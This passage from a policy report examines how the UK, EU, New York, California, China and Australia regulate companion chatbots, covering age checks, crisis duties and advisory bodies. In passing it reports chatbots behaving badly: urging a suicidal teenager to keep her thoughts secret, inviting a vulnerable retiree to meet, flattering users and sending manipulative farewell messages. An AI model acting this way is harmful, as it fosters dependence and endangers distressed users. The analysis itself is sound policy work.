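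The report's influence is clearer elsewhere in the proposal. Fegert and Melchior wanted companies to prove that a service is safe for minors before offering it, and von der Leyen used the same idea to present the draft law. The law would also switch off AI companions for minors by default. The Commission says it built on the panel's work. However, campaigners had asked for much the same. Officials had also probably started drafting before the report arrived, because nine weeks is a short time to draft a law.

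In *Europäische Union*, a collection of expert reactions from the Science Media Center Germany, outside researchers considered the approach good but were unsure whether it could work in practice (Margraf, Brandhorst and colleagues, 2026). The European Parliament and national governments still have to agree on the law, so the dispute over age is likely to return.

### What children were asked

Children and young people submitted about 14,000 responses to the UK consultation. The government also held seven in-person youth events, including in Belfast and Brighton, with the help of youth organisations. In the children's consultation, 34% of respondents opposed age restrictions and 47% wanted under-16s to have access to some platforms.

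Ministers went ahead with the ban, arguing that the existing system was failing children. They were entitled to, since consultation gives no one a veto and the panel had also found children divided on restrictions. The government at least published figures that counted against its decision. It also produced a version of the July response for young people, who had told officials they wanted to know the reasons for the new rules.

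The young people's survey was open to anyone up to the age of 21, and the chatbot figures that the July response takes from it come from 16-to-21-year-olds. The case for mandatory breaks therefore rests partly on the views of adults, to whom the breaks will not apply. The response includes no comparable figure for 12-year-olds, who may use chatbots differently.

In the EU, youth representatives attended all three panel meetings, and Gonçalves helped draft the report. Many of the representatives spoke for national youth councils and may well have been adults. The Commission gives ages for only two participants, who were 15 and 17. Both attended the last meeting, four weeks before the report was published.

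Children also took part in separate events. In April, 20 children and young people from different EU countries met in Berlin to discuss mental health. They asked for schools to teach health properly so that they would not have to look for the missing information online. Fegert and Melchior add that children in Bulgaria reported getting health information mainly from AI tools. An expert panel could easily miss this, and it suggests that better health lessons might reduce some children's reliance on chatbots without any restrictions.

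The co-chairs recommend that governments tell children what happened to their contributions. The Commission was slow to do so. It published its guide to the report for children and teenagers on 16 September, two months after the report and a day before the draft law. A child who relied on the guide therefore had no real chance to respond before the Commission settled its proposal.

Events like these may also miss the children who matter most here. A teenager who confides in a chatbot because they have no one else is unlikely to belong to a youth council or travel to a workshop. Social workers and therapists, such as those Cha and colleagues interviewed, meet more of these children and could tell a panel what they hear without naming anyone.

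### OpenAI's advisers and the coalition it funded

The British and EU panels dealt only with children, so they did not represent vulnerable adults such as Thongbue Wongbandue, the retired chef whom a Meta chatbot invited to New York. OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI covers healthy use of AI at all ages. In October 2025, the company appointed the council's eight members, mostly clinicians and researchers who work on technology and mental health. Critics pointed out that none of them specialised in suicide prevention, although families were already suing OpenAI over suicides.

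On the day OpenAI introduced the council, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults who had verified their age. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that council members had objected at a meeting in January, warning that sexual conversations could make users emotionally dependent and that minors might get past the age checks. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely.

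The advisers may have helped to stop it, which would be a larger effect than anyone can trace to the UK panel. But employees and investors also had doubts, and the council does not publish its advice, so outsiders know about the dispute only because someone told journalists. Altman's announcement also suggests that the company made its plan before consulting the advisers. OpenAI could show them patterns in real conversations that no government panel has seen, but how much it shares is unclear. The company has said, accurately, that it remains responsible for its own decisions, which also means it can overrule the council in private.

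OpenAI has also paid for advocacy on child safety. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which had been preparing rival California ballot measures on children's use of AI, agreed to back a joint one. OpenAI then funded the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which campaigned for similar rules. According to the San Francisco Standard, the coalition sought support from child safety groups, some of which did not know OpenAI was funding it.

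A company may campaign for a law, and the proposals could be good ones whoever pays. But a legislator who sees a list of children's charities will assume that they reached their views without help from the industry. Groups that work with OpenAI can still criticize its products, as Common Sense Media's institute did that October when it rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk. Legislators could require every coalition that lobbies on a child safety bill to name its main funders on its letters and website, so that charities would know who funded it before they joined.

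## Which services the rules reach and how users' ages are checked

The age limits that British and European leaders announced in 2026 will protect a child only if the law covers the service the child is using and the company can tell the user is a child. Britain's Online Safety Act applies to some chatbots but not to others that carry much the same risk, and every way of checking ages makes mistakes.

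### Three categories and the chatbots outside them

The Act regulates three kinds of service. A user-to-user service lets people share messages, images or other material with one another, as social networks do. A search service lets people search more than one website or database. The third kind publishes pornography. According to Ofcom, providers of the first two must deal with illegal content and content that harms children, while a service that only publishes pornography mainly has to keep children out with effective age checks.

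A standalone chatbot can fall outside all three. For example, suppose a girl confides in a companion app. The Act doesn't apply if the app doesn't let users share content with each other, its model writes replies without searching for anything, and a filter blocks pornography.

This is why Ofcom could investigate X over the Grok images but not the separate Grok app. On X, Grok's account posted images where other users could see them, which made them shared content on a user-to-user service. In the app, an image went only to the person who asked for it, so Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there. It could investigate only whether xAI, Grok's developer, had adequate age checks for pornography, and it was still deciding whether to do so. It had already opened a case on those grounds against Novi, a companion chatbot service, according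 to GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety*.

The Act may cover a chatbot service without covering every reply it produces. Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, points out that "user-generated content" means content another user may encounter, which a private chat normally isn't. Search content must respond to a user's search request, and it's unclear whether a search that the chatbot runs by itself counts. Ofcom took a broader view in 2024, when it told companies that the Act covered anything produced by chatbots that users create and share, but its February 2026 statement was narrower. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* raises a similar doubt about chatbots that a company controls. ChatGPT can search the web, so the service is covered, but a reply to a suicidal user that it generates without searching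 probably isn't.

| Service | Duties now | What ministers could add |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on a social network, such as Grok's account on X | Illegal content and child safety duties for what users can share | Illegal content duties for private replies |
| Chatbot that searches the web | The same duties for search results, but probably not for text the model writes unaided | Illegal content duties for all replies |
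| Chatbot that can generate pornography, without search or sharing | Age checks | Illegal content duties |
| Chatbot that does none of these things | None | Illegal content duties |

### The power in the Crime and Policing Act

In April 2026, Parliament gave ministers the power to close this gap. Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets them amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit or assist certain serious crimes, called priority offences. The section defines an AI service as any internet service that can generate AI content, even if that is only a small part of the service. Under such regulations, a chatbot would no longer need to search the web or let users share its replies to be covered.

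Ministers can make providers of these services assess the risk of illegal content, reduce it, handle complaints and report child sexual abuse material. They can also give Ofcom power to order providers to hand over information and to fine them. The rules can cover foreign companies if people in the UK can use the service and there are reasonable grounds to think it poses a material risk of significant harm to them.

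Parliament must approve the regulations but cannot amend them. *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026) reported strong objections to this while the bill was before Parliament. Lorna Woods, a law professor who advises the Online Safety Act Network, said that this power and a similar one in another bill amounted to adding about a third to the Act. Other critics feared that companies would find it easier to lobby a few ministers than hundreds of MPs, and easier to challenge rules that Parliament had barely debated.

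The government answered in the *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), by the Home Office and two other departments, that it did not yet have the evidence to write detailed duties and could not keep waiting for a suitable bill. It also argued that the power is limited to illegal content and to duties like those already in the Act. Elena Martellozzo, a criminologist, told Yan that the amendments "aren't necessarily a blank cheque". The limits are real, but they are also why the power leaves so much out.

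### The consultation of December 2026

On 8 December UK ministers began consulting on how to use the power. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reported that they were asking how, not whether, to close the gap, and that they proposed a new category of AI services for Ofcom to oversee. They want views on which services to include and what those services should have to do. The consultation covers chatbots, image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) also lists code generators.

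The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and regulations are to follow later that year. Ministers had to give Parliament a progress report by 31 December 2026 unless they had already submitted draft regulations. Because the consultation runs past that deadline, the progress report can describe plans but not final rules.

The choice of exemptions may matter most. Ministers can use the power to exempt kinds of service or to set thresholds, and there are good reasons for some exemptions. Rei-Anderson, for example, asks how a site such as Hugging Face could assess the risk of each of the vast number of downloadable models it hosts. An exemption for small companies would be much harder to defend, because it could cover services such as Nomi, which had no dedicated safety staff.

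Lawyers disagree about how much to adapt the existing duties. Lauro Fava of the law firm Pinsent Masons argued in *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’* that the legislation was already too prescriptive. Rei-Anderson worries that duties written for social networks won't fit chatbots. For example, the duties require a company to consider how quickly and widely content may spread, but a chatbot's message to one lonely person doesn't spread. Poor fit is a bigger problem than complexity, because even a simple duty that doesn't fit chatbots would produce risk assessments without making anyone safer. Rei-Anderson also warns that companies might meet the duties by monitoring private conversations.

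The gap also affects coroners' investigations into children's deaths. A part of the 2026 Act that was not yet in force when the Act passed will require coroners in England and Wales to tell Ofcom within five working days about most deaths they investigate of children aged 5 to 17. Ofcom can then order services popular with children to preserve the child's data. These automatic orders can go only to services the Online Safety Act regulates, so the provider of a standalone chatbot could lawfully delete conversations that might explain a death.

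### What the repair leaves out

Ministers may use the new power to change almost any part of the Online Safety Act except the definition of "harm", but only to deal with illegal content or priority offences, so it does not cover lawful conversations. Woods told Yan that this leaves only "a partial solution", because chatbots can also damage people's mental health or become addictive. The chatbot that tells a suicidal 16-year-old that her feelings can stay between them would probably not break any rule made under this power.

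It is unclear whether a chatbot's encouragement of suicide or self-harm counts as illegal content. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* gives such encouragement as an example of dangerous but legal content, while the government lists it among the illegal content it wants to stop. Part of the difficulty is that encouraging suicide is a crime only if the person intends to encourage it, and a chatbot has no intentions that a court would recognise. Taylor Wessing notes that companies have no duty to act on content that doesn't meet the definition of illegal content. Ministers can use the regulations to define terms for AI-generated content, and they should state explicitly whether this material is illegal. Otherwise a company covered by the Act could still argue that its chatbot's replies encouraging suicide or self-harm were lawful.

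A second law passed in April, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, does reach lawful services, but only to protect children. It lets ministers require a service to keep out children below a chosen age or restrict particular features. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) explains that ministers must use this power but can choose how. The UK government expects the ban on social media for under-16s to take effect in spring 2027, and promised further regulations within a year of its July response. According to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*, ministers can also set the age, from 13 to 16, at which children may consent to the use of their data, and make rules on verifying it.

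The first law gives little protection to a widower who becomes dependent on a standalone companion app, and the second gives him none. Children get more protection, but only if the company knows they are children.

### How a company estimates age

Age assurance means any method of checking or estimating a user's age. Asking users to type in a date of birth barely counts, because many children enter a false one. In research Ofcom published in 2022, about a third of 8-to-17-year-olds with a social media profile had given an adult age. The UK government has promised "rigorous age checks" for its new restrictions, and companies have three main ways to carry them out.

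The most exact method is to check a document. The user photographs a passport or driving licence, and software looks for signs of forgery. It then compares the portrait on the document with a live picture of the user, so that a child can't use an older sibling's licence. Often a contractor does this and tells the chatbot company only whether the user passed. Bank, mobile phone and credit card records can also be used, since the provider has already checked the customer's age.

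Facial age estimation uses a model trained on photographs of people of known age to estimate a user's age from a selfie. It doesn't require a document or the user's identity. The estimate is often wrong by a few years, so companies can set the pass mark well above the legal age. If an adult service sets it at 25, few 16-year-olds get in, but many 22-year-olds have to show a document.

The third method infers age from behaviour. OpenAI began using age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. Its model uses the age of the account, the times when the person is usually active, how they use the service and the age they have given. If the model can't determine a user's age, ChatGPT applies the settings for teenagers, which an adult can remove with a selfie or an identity document. Most adults never have to prove their age, but the model needs some account history, so a new user in distress may be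 the hardest to classify.

Age estimates based on a user's behaviour can also be wrong. A teacher preparing lessons may ask about the same homework as a pupil. An adult with a learning disability or limited English may write in a way that a model associates with children, though nobody appears to have published figures on how often this happens.

### A worked example

Small error rates in age checks can affect many people. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100,000 are minors. If its age check misses 10% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, it misclassifies 10,000 minors and 45,000 adults.

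- Minors treated as adults: 10% of 100,000, or 10,000.
- Adults treated as minors: 5% of 900,000, or 45,000.
- Minors correctly restricted: 90,000.

The check restricts 135,000 people, and a third of them are adults. The company can catch more minors by restricting accounts at a lower level of suspicion. Suppose a stricter setting misses only 4% of minors but flags 15% of adults. It would miss 4,000 minors instead of 10,000 and restrict 135,000 adults instead of 45,000, which is 15 more adults for each additional minor caught.

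The result also depends on what share of users are minors. If only 20,000 of the million users were minors, the original check would restrict 18,000 minors and 49,000 adults, so nearly three quarters of the restricted users would be adults. A regulator therefore learns very little from a company that reports only that its check is "95% accurate".

How much these errors matter depends on the restriction. An adult who temporarily loses access to sexual role-play loses less than one who can't use the chatbot at all. Many of the 45,000 would pass a second check. If 30,000 of them proved their age with a document, the other 15,000 would stay restricted because they had no suitable document, didn't trust the company or didn't think it was worth the effort.

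### What the measurements show

Real error rates are not obviously better than the invented ones. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's age prediction had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, the imaginary service would let through about 12,000 children. The figure describes one stage of a changing system, and judging it fully would also require knowing what share of adults the system wrongly restricted.

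The best-known independent tests of software that estimates age from faces come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2024 it reported results for six programs on millions of official photographs. The average error on visa photographs had fallen to 3.1 years, from 4.3 years for the best program in 2014. Error rates were almost always higher for women than for men. Newer programs are probably better, but a selfie taken in poor light is harder to judge than a visa photograph.

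An average error of around three years in facial age estimates is tolerable for keeping ten-year-olds off an adult service, but it is a serious problem at 16, the age limit the UK has chosen for social media, because 15- and 16-year-olds look alike. A trial commissioned by the Australian government found in 2025 that age checks could work, but that facial estimates were much less dependable within two or three years of the limit. Setting the pass mark well above the limit is also less useful at 16. If the pass mark were 19, many 16-to-18-year-olds would need another form of proof, which they are less likely than adults to have. Credit cards would not help 16- and 17-year-olds, because UK banks issue them only to adults.

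Ofcom has to be ready to enforce that limit by spring 2027, but existing age checks for pornography were designed for a limit of 18. Ofcom could make enforcement easier by requiring companies to report both kinds of error separately for 14-, 15-, 16- and 17-year-olds, because an average across all ages would hide the errors that matter most.

### How children get round the checks

A test's error rates hold only if the person in front of the camera is the person who will use the account. At home, a child can ask an older sister to take the selfie, use a parent's account or switch on a VPN. In the worked example, if one in five of the 90,000 minors whom the check catches got around it, another 18,000 would get through, which is more than the check itself missed.

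After UK age checks for pornography began in July 2025, Ofcom estimated that daily VPN users more than doubled, from about 650,000 to over 1.4 million in August. By November the number had fallen to about 900,000. The rise shows that many people wanted to avoid the checks, but adults also have reasons not to show a passport to a pornography site, and these figures don't show how many of the users were children.

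Checks can also fail even when a child doesn't try to get around them, as they did for a time with some pornography on X. Some companies may not want the checks to work. Chub AI, for example, suggested that Australians use a VPN.

Children's exposure to harmful material is a better test of the rules than whether children have passed an age check. In *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), the chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in this exposure nine months after the child safety duties began. This is discouraging, but it doesn't show that age checks are useless, because the duties cover much more than age checks and some services may have been slow to comply. It also isn't direct evidence about chatbots. Still, ministers who plan to rely on age checks for chatbots should want to know why the duties made so little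 difference in their first nine months.

### Australia's codes for companion chatbots

Australia avoided the British gap by basing its rules on what a service can produce. Its codes on age-restricted material, in force since 9 March 2026, apply to companion chatbots as well as to app stores, social media and pornography sites. Broadly, a companion chatbot that can hold sexually explicit conversations or produce material on suicide and self-harm must check that users are adults before exposing them to such content. The codes apply even if the chatbot never searches the web and only the user sees its replies.

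Unlike Britain's power over AI content, the codes also cover some lawful material. They protect children from certain content but do little about dependence that grows through harmless messages.

Some companies, such as Character.AI, introduced age checks, while Chub AI withdrew from the country. Children who had been using Chub AI are probably better off without it. But when a service leaves, regulators can no longer question the company, and its former users may move to a service the regulators have never heard of.

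### Privacy and exclusion

The privacy objection to age checks is stronger for chatbots than for most websites. A check that links a passport to an account could attach a legal name to months of conversation about an affair, an illness or thoughts of suicide. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users. Some people, including adults who have told no one else about a problem, may not confide in a chatbot that asks for a passport first.

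Supporters reply that a company needs to know only whether someone is old enough. A separate body can check a document once and give the user a digital token that confirms only that they are over 18. By May 2026 the European Commission had set out a common approach to age verification technology across the EU, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital regulation* (2026). Such tokens address the passport problem well if the issuer can't see where people use them. They don't address the objection to behavioural prediction, which analyses how people use the chatbot. OpenAI already holds that information, but guessing someone's age from it is a new use, and users can't easily tell what led to the guess.

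Other people are excluded because they can't prove their age, such as migrants whose documents the software doesn't accept, older people without a smartphone camera, or teenagers whose families have never bought them a passport. The Australian trial also found that facial estimates could be less accurate for people who weren't white. The usual response is to offer several methods and an appeal to a person, which helps, but someone who lacks documents and whose face the software misjudges may fail every automated method.

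A company can reduce both problems by asking for less proof of age where the risk is lower. If its chatbot gives every user a crisis line and never claims to be human, the company doesn't need to check ages to provide those protections. It can then ask for documents or selfies only for features that only adults should use, so an adult who refuses to show a passport can still use the rest of the chatbot.

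## What the new rules require of chatbot makers

Once a company knows that a user is 14, what it must do differently depends on where the child lives. New York has banned particular kinds of chatbot behaviour. China requires companies to watch for users who are in crisis or becoming dependent. California requires a procedure for responding to suicidal users and has added yearly risk assessments and outside audits. The UK's compulsory breaks and the EU's restrictions on companion chatbots are still plans.

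| Rules | Main duties | People protected | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Crisis procedure, disclosure, break reminders | All users, with extra duties for known minors | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| China's measures on human-like AI | Respond to dependence and crisis; no virtual partners for minors | All users, with extra duties for minors and older people | In force since 15 July 2026 |
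| California, SB 1119 | Risk assessment, independent audit, alerts to parents | Minors | Signed 10 September 2026 |
| New York's companion law | Twelve banned features | Under-18s and users of unchecked age | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| UK commitments | Breaks, no sexual role-play | Under-18s | Announced June and July 2026; need regulations |
| EU Kids Act | Companions off by default | Minors | Proposed September 2026 |

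### New York's list of unsafe features

The amended bill behind New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), defines twelve "unsafe AI companion features". A chatbot has one if, at any point in a conversation, its design leads it to do any of these things:

- suggest that it is human, alive or able to feel human emotions
- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure
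- present replies as its personal opinions, or make emotional appeals
- flatter the user or behave sycophantically
- raise the user's emotions without being asked, beyond a direct response to what the user wrote
- use information about the user's health, wellbeing or personal life from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago
- deceive minors about being a machine without feelings
- simulate companionship or deceive minors in some other way that the attorney general has identified by regulation
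- endorse, promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
- encourage the user to keep the conversations secret, withdraw from people or avoid seeking help
- put keeping the user engaged ahead of its own safety guardrails
- produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material

The ban on encouraging secrecy fits the case of the 16-year-old whose chatbot suggested that she hide her suicidal thoughts from her mother. The attorney general would not have to prove that she was dependent on the chatbot or that the company meant to harm her.

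The bill also covers general-purpose chatbots. It exempts systems that a business uses internally. It also exempts customer service bots and tools for research or technical help, but only if they can't talk about anything else, so ChatGPT would not be exempt.

A company must establish that a user is an adult before offering the banned features. The governor's office confirmed that the ban covers anyone whose age has not been checked (Stanciuc, 2026, *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*). An adult who skips the age check will get the teenagers' version. This could protect confused retirees like Thongbue Wongbandue, but only until they prove their age.

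Several items in the bill are vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told Levy that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The bill doesn't define flattery, for example, so a chatbot that calls a pupil's essay brilliant might break the law. One that introduces itself as the pupil's tutor might count as claiming a professional relationship.

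The Business Council, an employers' group, argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, its memo on an earlier version of the bill, that the bill would effectively ban minors from useful educational and research tools. That seems exaggerated, since a company can remove the praise and the persona from a maths tutor and still teach maths. But the bill sets no acceptable error rate, and no developer can promise that a language model will never flatter anyone.

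Two of the bans could make chatbots less safe. Cha and colleagues interviewed child-protection practitioners, who valued chatbots that asked about a child's circumstances. If a girl writes that everyone hates her, asking what happened is probably a direct response. But if she asks for help with homework and mentions that she hasn't slept for four days, a cautious company might train its chatbot to stick to the homework.

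The limit on memory is a reasonable response to dependence, because a shared history helps make a chatbot feel like a friend. But the limit also covers information that could keep a child safe. If a boy told a chatbot on Monday that he was planning suicide, it could not use that information on Tuesday, when he asks an innocent-sounding question about medicines. Nor could it remember a nut allergy when suggesting recipes. The bill has no exception for safety, and legislators should add one.

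The list prohibits certain chatbot behavior but doesn't require companies to help a child in crisis. New York's earlier companion law, which remains in force, does. It requires companies to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026).

### China's duty to notice and respond

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued measures on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. The measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation of the full text by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa. Tools for customer service, work, study and research aren't covered unless they also provide such interaction. Latham & Watkins'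 *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) adds that the measures probably don't apply to providers based abroad.

The rules require more of companies as the risk to the user increases. Companies must tell every user that they are talking to AI and, after every two hours of continuous use, remind them to watch the time. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the company must use a pop-up or similar notice to remind them again that the replies come from AI. If a user shows extreme emotion, the chatbot must try to calm them and encourage them to seek help.

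If a user is clearly in danger of suicide or self-harm, or is suffering a serious financial loss, the company must step in and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. The financial trigger, which New York's list lacks, could help an older man who tells his companion chatbot that he is sending his savings to someone he met online.

Companies also may not design the service to replace users' social lives or make users dependent on it. They may not indulge users so much that it causes dependence and damages their real relationships. When a user asks to leave, the service must end the conversation promptly and not try to prolong it. This rules out the manipulative farewell messages that researchers documented in companion apps.

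The measures ban virtual partners and relatives for minors. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other human-like service. Companies must also provide a minor mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality, and let guardians receive safety alerts, block characters and limit spending.

The provisions for older people are much weaker. Companies must guide them towards healthy use, display risks prominently and respond promptly to their questions and requests for help. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), the draft published for comment on 27 December, had stronger provisions for older users and weaker ones for children.

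| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Emotional interaction | Continuing emotional interaction, with named exemptions |
| User clearly intends suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation, and the company contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The company provides help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Companionship for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; consent for other services under 14 |
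| Older users | No imitation of their relatives or certain other people close to them | No such ban; guidance and risk warnings |
| After two hours of use | Reminder to pause | Reminder to watch the time |
| Training models on conversations | Separate consent for all conversation data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information only |

Dropping the human takeover requirement is the hardest change to judge. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cited the scholar Jeremy Daum's warning that a stranger suddenly joining a seemingly private conversation could make things worse. Large services would also need trained staff at all hours. However, without a takeover, the model keeps talking while the company tries to reach a relative, and companion apps have done very badly in tests of such conversations. A company could instead offer the user a person to talk to, which the final text allows but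 doesn't require.

Contacting a guardian is risky because the guardian may be the cause of the child's distress. The measures make no exception for this, though they let the company call an emergency contact instead.

The final text leaves out a ban on chatbots that imitate an older user's relatives. A widow can therefore choose to use a chatbot that imitates her late husband, as some would want to. But the ban would have protected people with dementia, who may not understand that the voice is artificial.

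The legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the measures for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable, and propose adding a person's mental condition. The single criterion is in effect age, because only minors and older people have their own articles. A 35-year-old with a history of psychosis has the same protection as anyone else that age, though the crisis duties apply to everyone.

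The measures don't define dependence, although a company has to recognise it before it can respond. Large services must also file safety assessments with provincial regulators. Just Security points out that these assessments don't treat dependence as a separate category. They do cover how long people use the service and how the company handles crises, so a regulator could spot unusually heavy use but might not learn how it affected people.

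### The withdrawal of China's personas

China's biggest platforms responded to the measures by removing user-created personas, but kept their general-purpose assistants. According to Just Security, Tencent's Yuanbao removed its personas on 30 June. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, which had roughly 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March, did the same around 15 July. Caixin Global (2026) also attributed Alibaba and ByteDance's decision to the new rules.

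The measures ban virtual partners only for minors, so the companies went further than required. It is unclear how much conversation counts as continuing emotional interaction, and a company whose main product is an assistant had little reason to find out. As a result, many adults lost their chatbot companions because of a rule meant to make companionship safer.

Users of Doubao and Qwen had about ten days' notice that they would lose their AI companions. On the social network Rednote, some mourned personas modelled on dead relatives or partners, and others were angry at losing a companion they had talked to every day for two years. Some parents of young children were relieved. The measures require companies to warn users before closing a service but set no minimum notice period. Users may copy their chat histories, but this does not preserve the companion.

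These posts resemble those the UK's AI Security Institute studied when a companion service went down, and both sets come only from people who felt strongly enough to write. They still suggest that regulators should ask for a much longer wind-down, with help for people who find it hard.

ByteDance directed Doubao users to its companion app, Maoxiang. Maoxiang's minor mode leaves only four personas, all tutors or homework helpers. But its privacy policy states only that the app "may" verify ages, and children can register with an adult's details. Smaller companion apps also kept running. Nobody appears to have measured how many people moved to them, or whether those who gave up companions are better off.

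### California's crisis procedure

SB 243, which California's governor signed in October 2025, requires chatbot operators to have protocols to detect, remove and respond to expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, according to *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The law leaves most of the details to companies. They can respond by referring a user to outside mental health services, CalMatters (2025) reported.

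The law also requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must take measures to keep sexually explicit material from minors. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. TechInformed reports that people who can show a violation injured them have a limited right to sue.

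California's SB 243 is easier to comply with than New York's law, because a company can write a procedure without monitoring every sentence its chatbot writes. But having a procedure doesn't ensure that it works well. When Liao and colleagues ran their tests, SB 243 had been in force for about six months, and companion apps still rarely referred simulated users with suicidal thoughts to crisis help. The testers may not have seen the versions that Californians use, so the results don't prove that anyone broke the law, but they do show why California's legislators wanted someone to check whether the procedures work.

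### Risk assessment and independent audit

California first considered a much stricter approach. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), which Governor Newsom vetoed that year, would have banned companion chatbots for children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or holding sexually explicit conversations. Almost any language model can produce a harmful reply if a user tries hard enough, which helps explain why Newsom worried about a total ban.

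SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, allows for some risk to remain but requires companies to look for it. GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, a bill tracker's summary from the following week, explains that operators must assess the risks to children every year, including how likely each harm is, and undergo an independent audit of their compliance with the law. Levy adds that operators must show how they tried to eliminate the risks.

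Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that the law also imposes time limits for minors and requires built-in mental health resources and safety plans. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the operator must alert the child's parents. An alert could save a child whose parents suspect nothing, but it has the same drawback as China's rule when the trouble is at home.

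The effect of the audits will depend on what auditors examine. According to a CalMatters Digital Democracy summary, a mid-2026 version of the bill required them to report whether a company had set up and followed policies to comply with the law. The lead auditor had to certify the results under penalty of perjury, which is a strong reason not to approve a company carelessly. But an auditor could truthfully certify that a company followed its policy on suicidal users even if the policy helped nobody. A useful audit would include test conversations that last for weeks, and clinicians would read a sample of them.

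According to GovBuddy, the audit reports stay confidential. This may encourage companies to be frank with auditors, and publishing full reports could reveal ways around a safeguard. But confidentiality also prevents parents from comparing chatbots and researchers from checking whether auditors apply the same standard. Publishing a few standard results for each product, such as how often it refers suicidal teenagers to help, would solve much of this problem without exposing the safeguards.

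The Senate passed an earlier version of the law 39 to 0. According to a California Legislature analysis, OpenAI supported the law, while the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version. OpenAI's support is a good sign that large companies can accept the duties, but it is weaker evidence about very small ones such as Nomi. An annual audit could be a heavy expense for Nomi, but its users need protection at least as much as ChatGPT's do.

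### Britain's breaks and limits on sexual content

The UK has promised three main changes for under-18s. It plans to keep them off chatbot services that mainly offer sexualised content, stop other chatbots from offering them sexual role-play features, and make chatbots introduce regular breaks. Customer service and business chatbots will be exempt, according to the UK government's July response to its consultation.

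In principle, the rule on role-play covers services that a ban on primarily sexual services would miss, such as a companion app where only a hundred of a thousand characters are sexual. The regulations will have to define both "primarily" and "sexual role-play" precisely enough for companies to apply them.

A larger gap remains for relationships that aren't sexual. A 13-year-old could still have a virtual boyfriend that tells her every night it loves her, as long as the conversation isn't sexual and she takes breaks. China bans virtual partners for minors, and New York bans chatbots from claiming a personal relationship with them.

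A ban on virtual partners would not cover chatbots acting as coaches and guardians, which Agarwal and colleagues linked to disruption in users' daily lives. New York's list covers these roles better because it also bans claims to professional relationships and authority. But its wording might rule out human-like personas in some supervised settings where the UK government sees benefits, such as practising a foreign language.

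The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, wrote in the July response that the UK was becoming the first country to ban sexualised AI chatbots for under-18s. That claim is doubtful, because China's measures took effect the same month and forbid obscene content for users of any age.

The UK government has also promised stronger action on chatbots that give children harmful mental health advice, and would consider banning children from some services if other measures failed. In its consultation, 18% of the 16-to-21-year-olds who answered the children's survey indicated that young people see chatbots as a source of emotional or mental health support. The medicines regulator can act against a chatbot that claims to diagnose or treat a condition, but many conversations about mental health are probably with general-purpose chatbots that make no such claim. In its response to the consultation, the government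 does not explain how it would deal with those chatbots.

By December 2026, the government had made the most progress on illegal content. The consultation it opened that month does not cover breaks or romantic attachment. The government's other chatbot commitments still depend on later regulations.

### Europe's companions off by default

The proposed EU Kids Act would switch off AI companions for minors by default. The European Commission also wants companies to show that their services are safe for minors before offering them, an approach often called safety by design. This would in principle keep unsafe products from reaching children, whereas under California's law a company looks for risks every year in a product that may already be on sale.

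The protection a default setting gives depends on who can change it. If a parent has to switch the companion on, the rule comes close to the supervised use that the Commission's expert co-chairs recommended, but if the child can do it in the settings menu, the rule works more like a warning.

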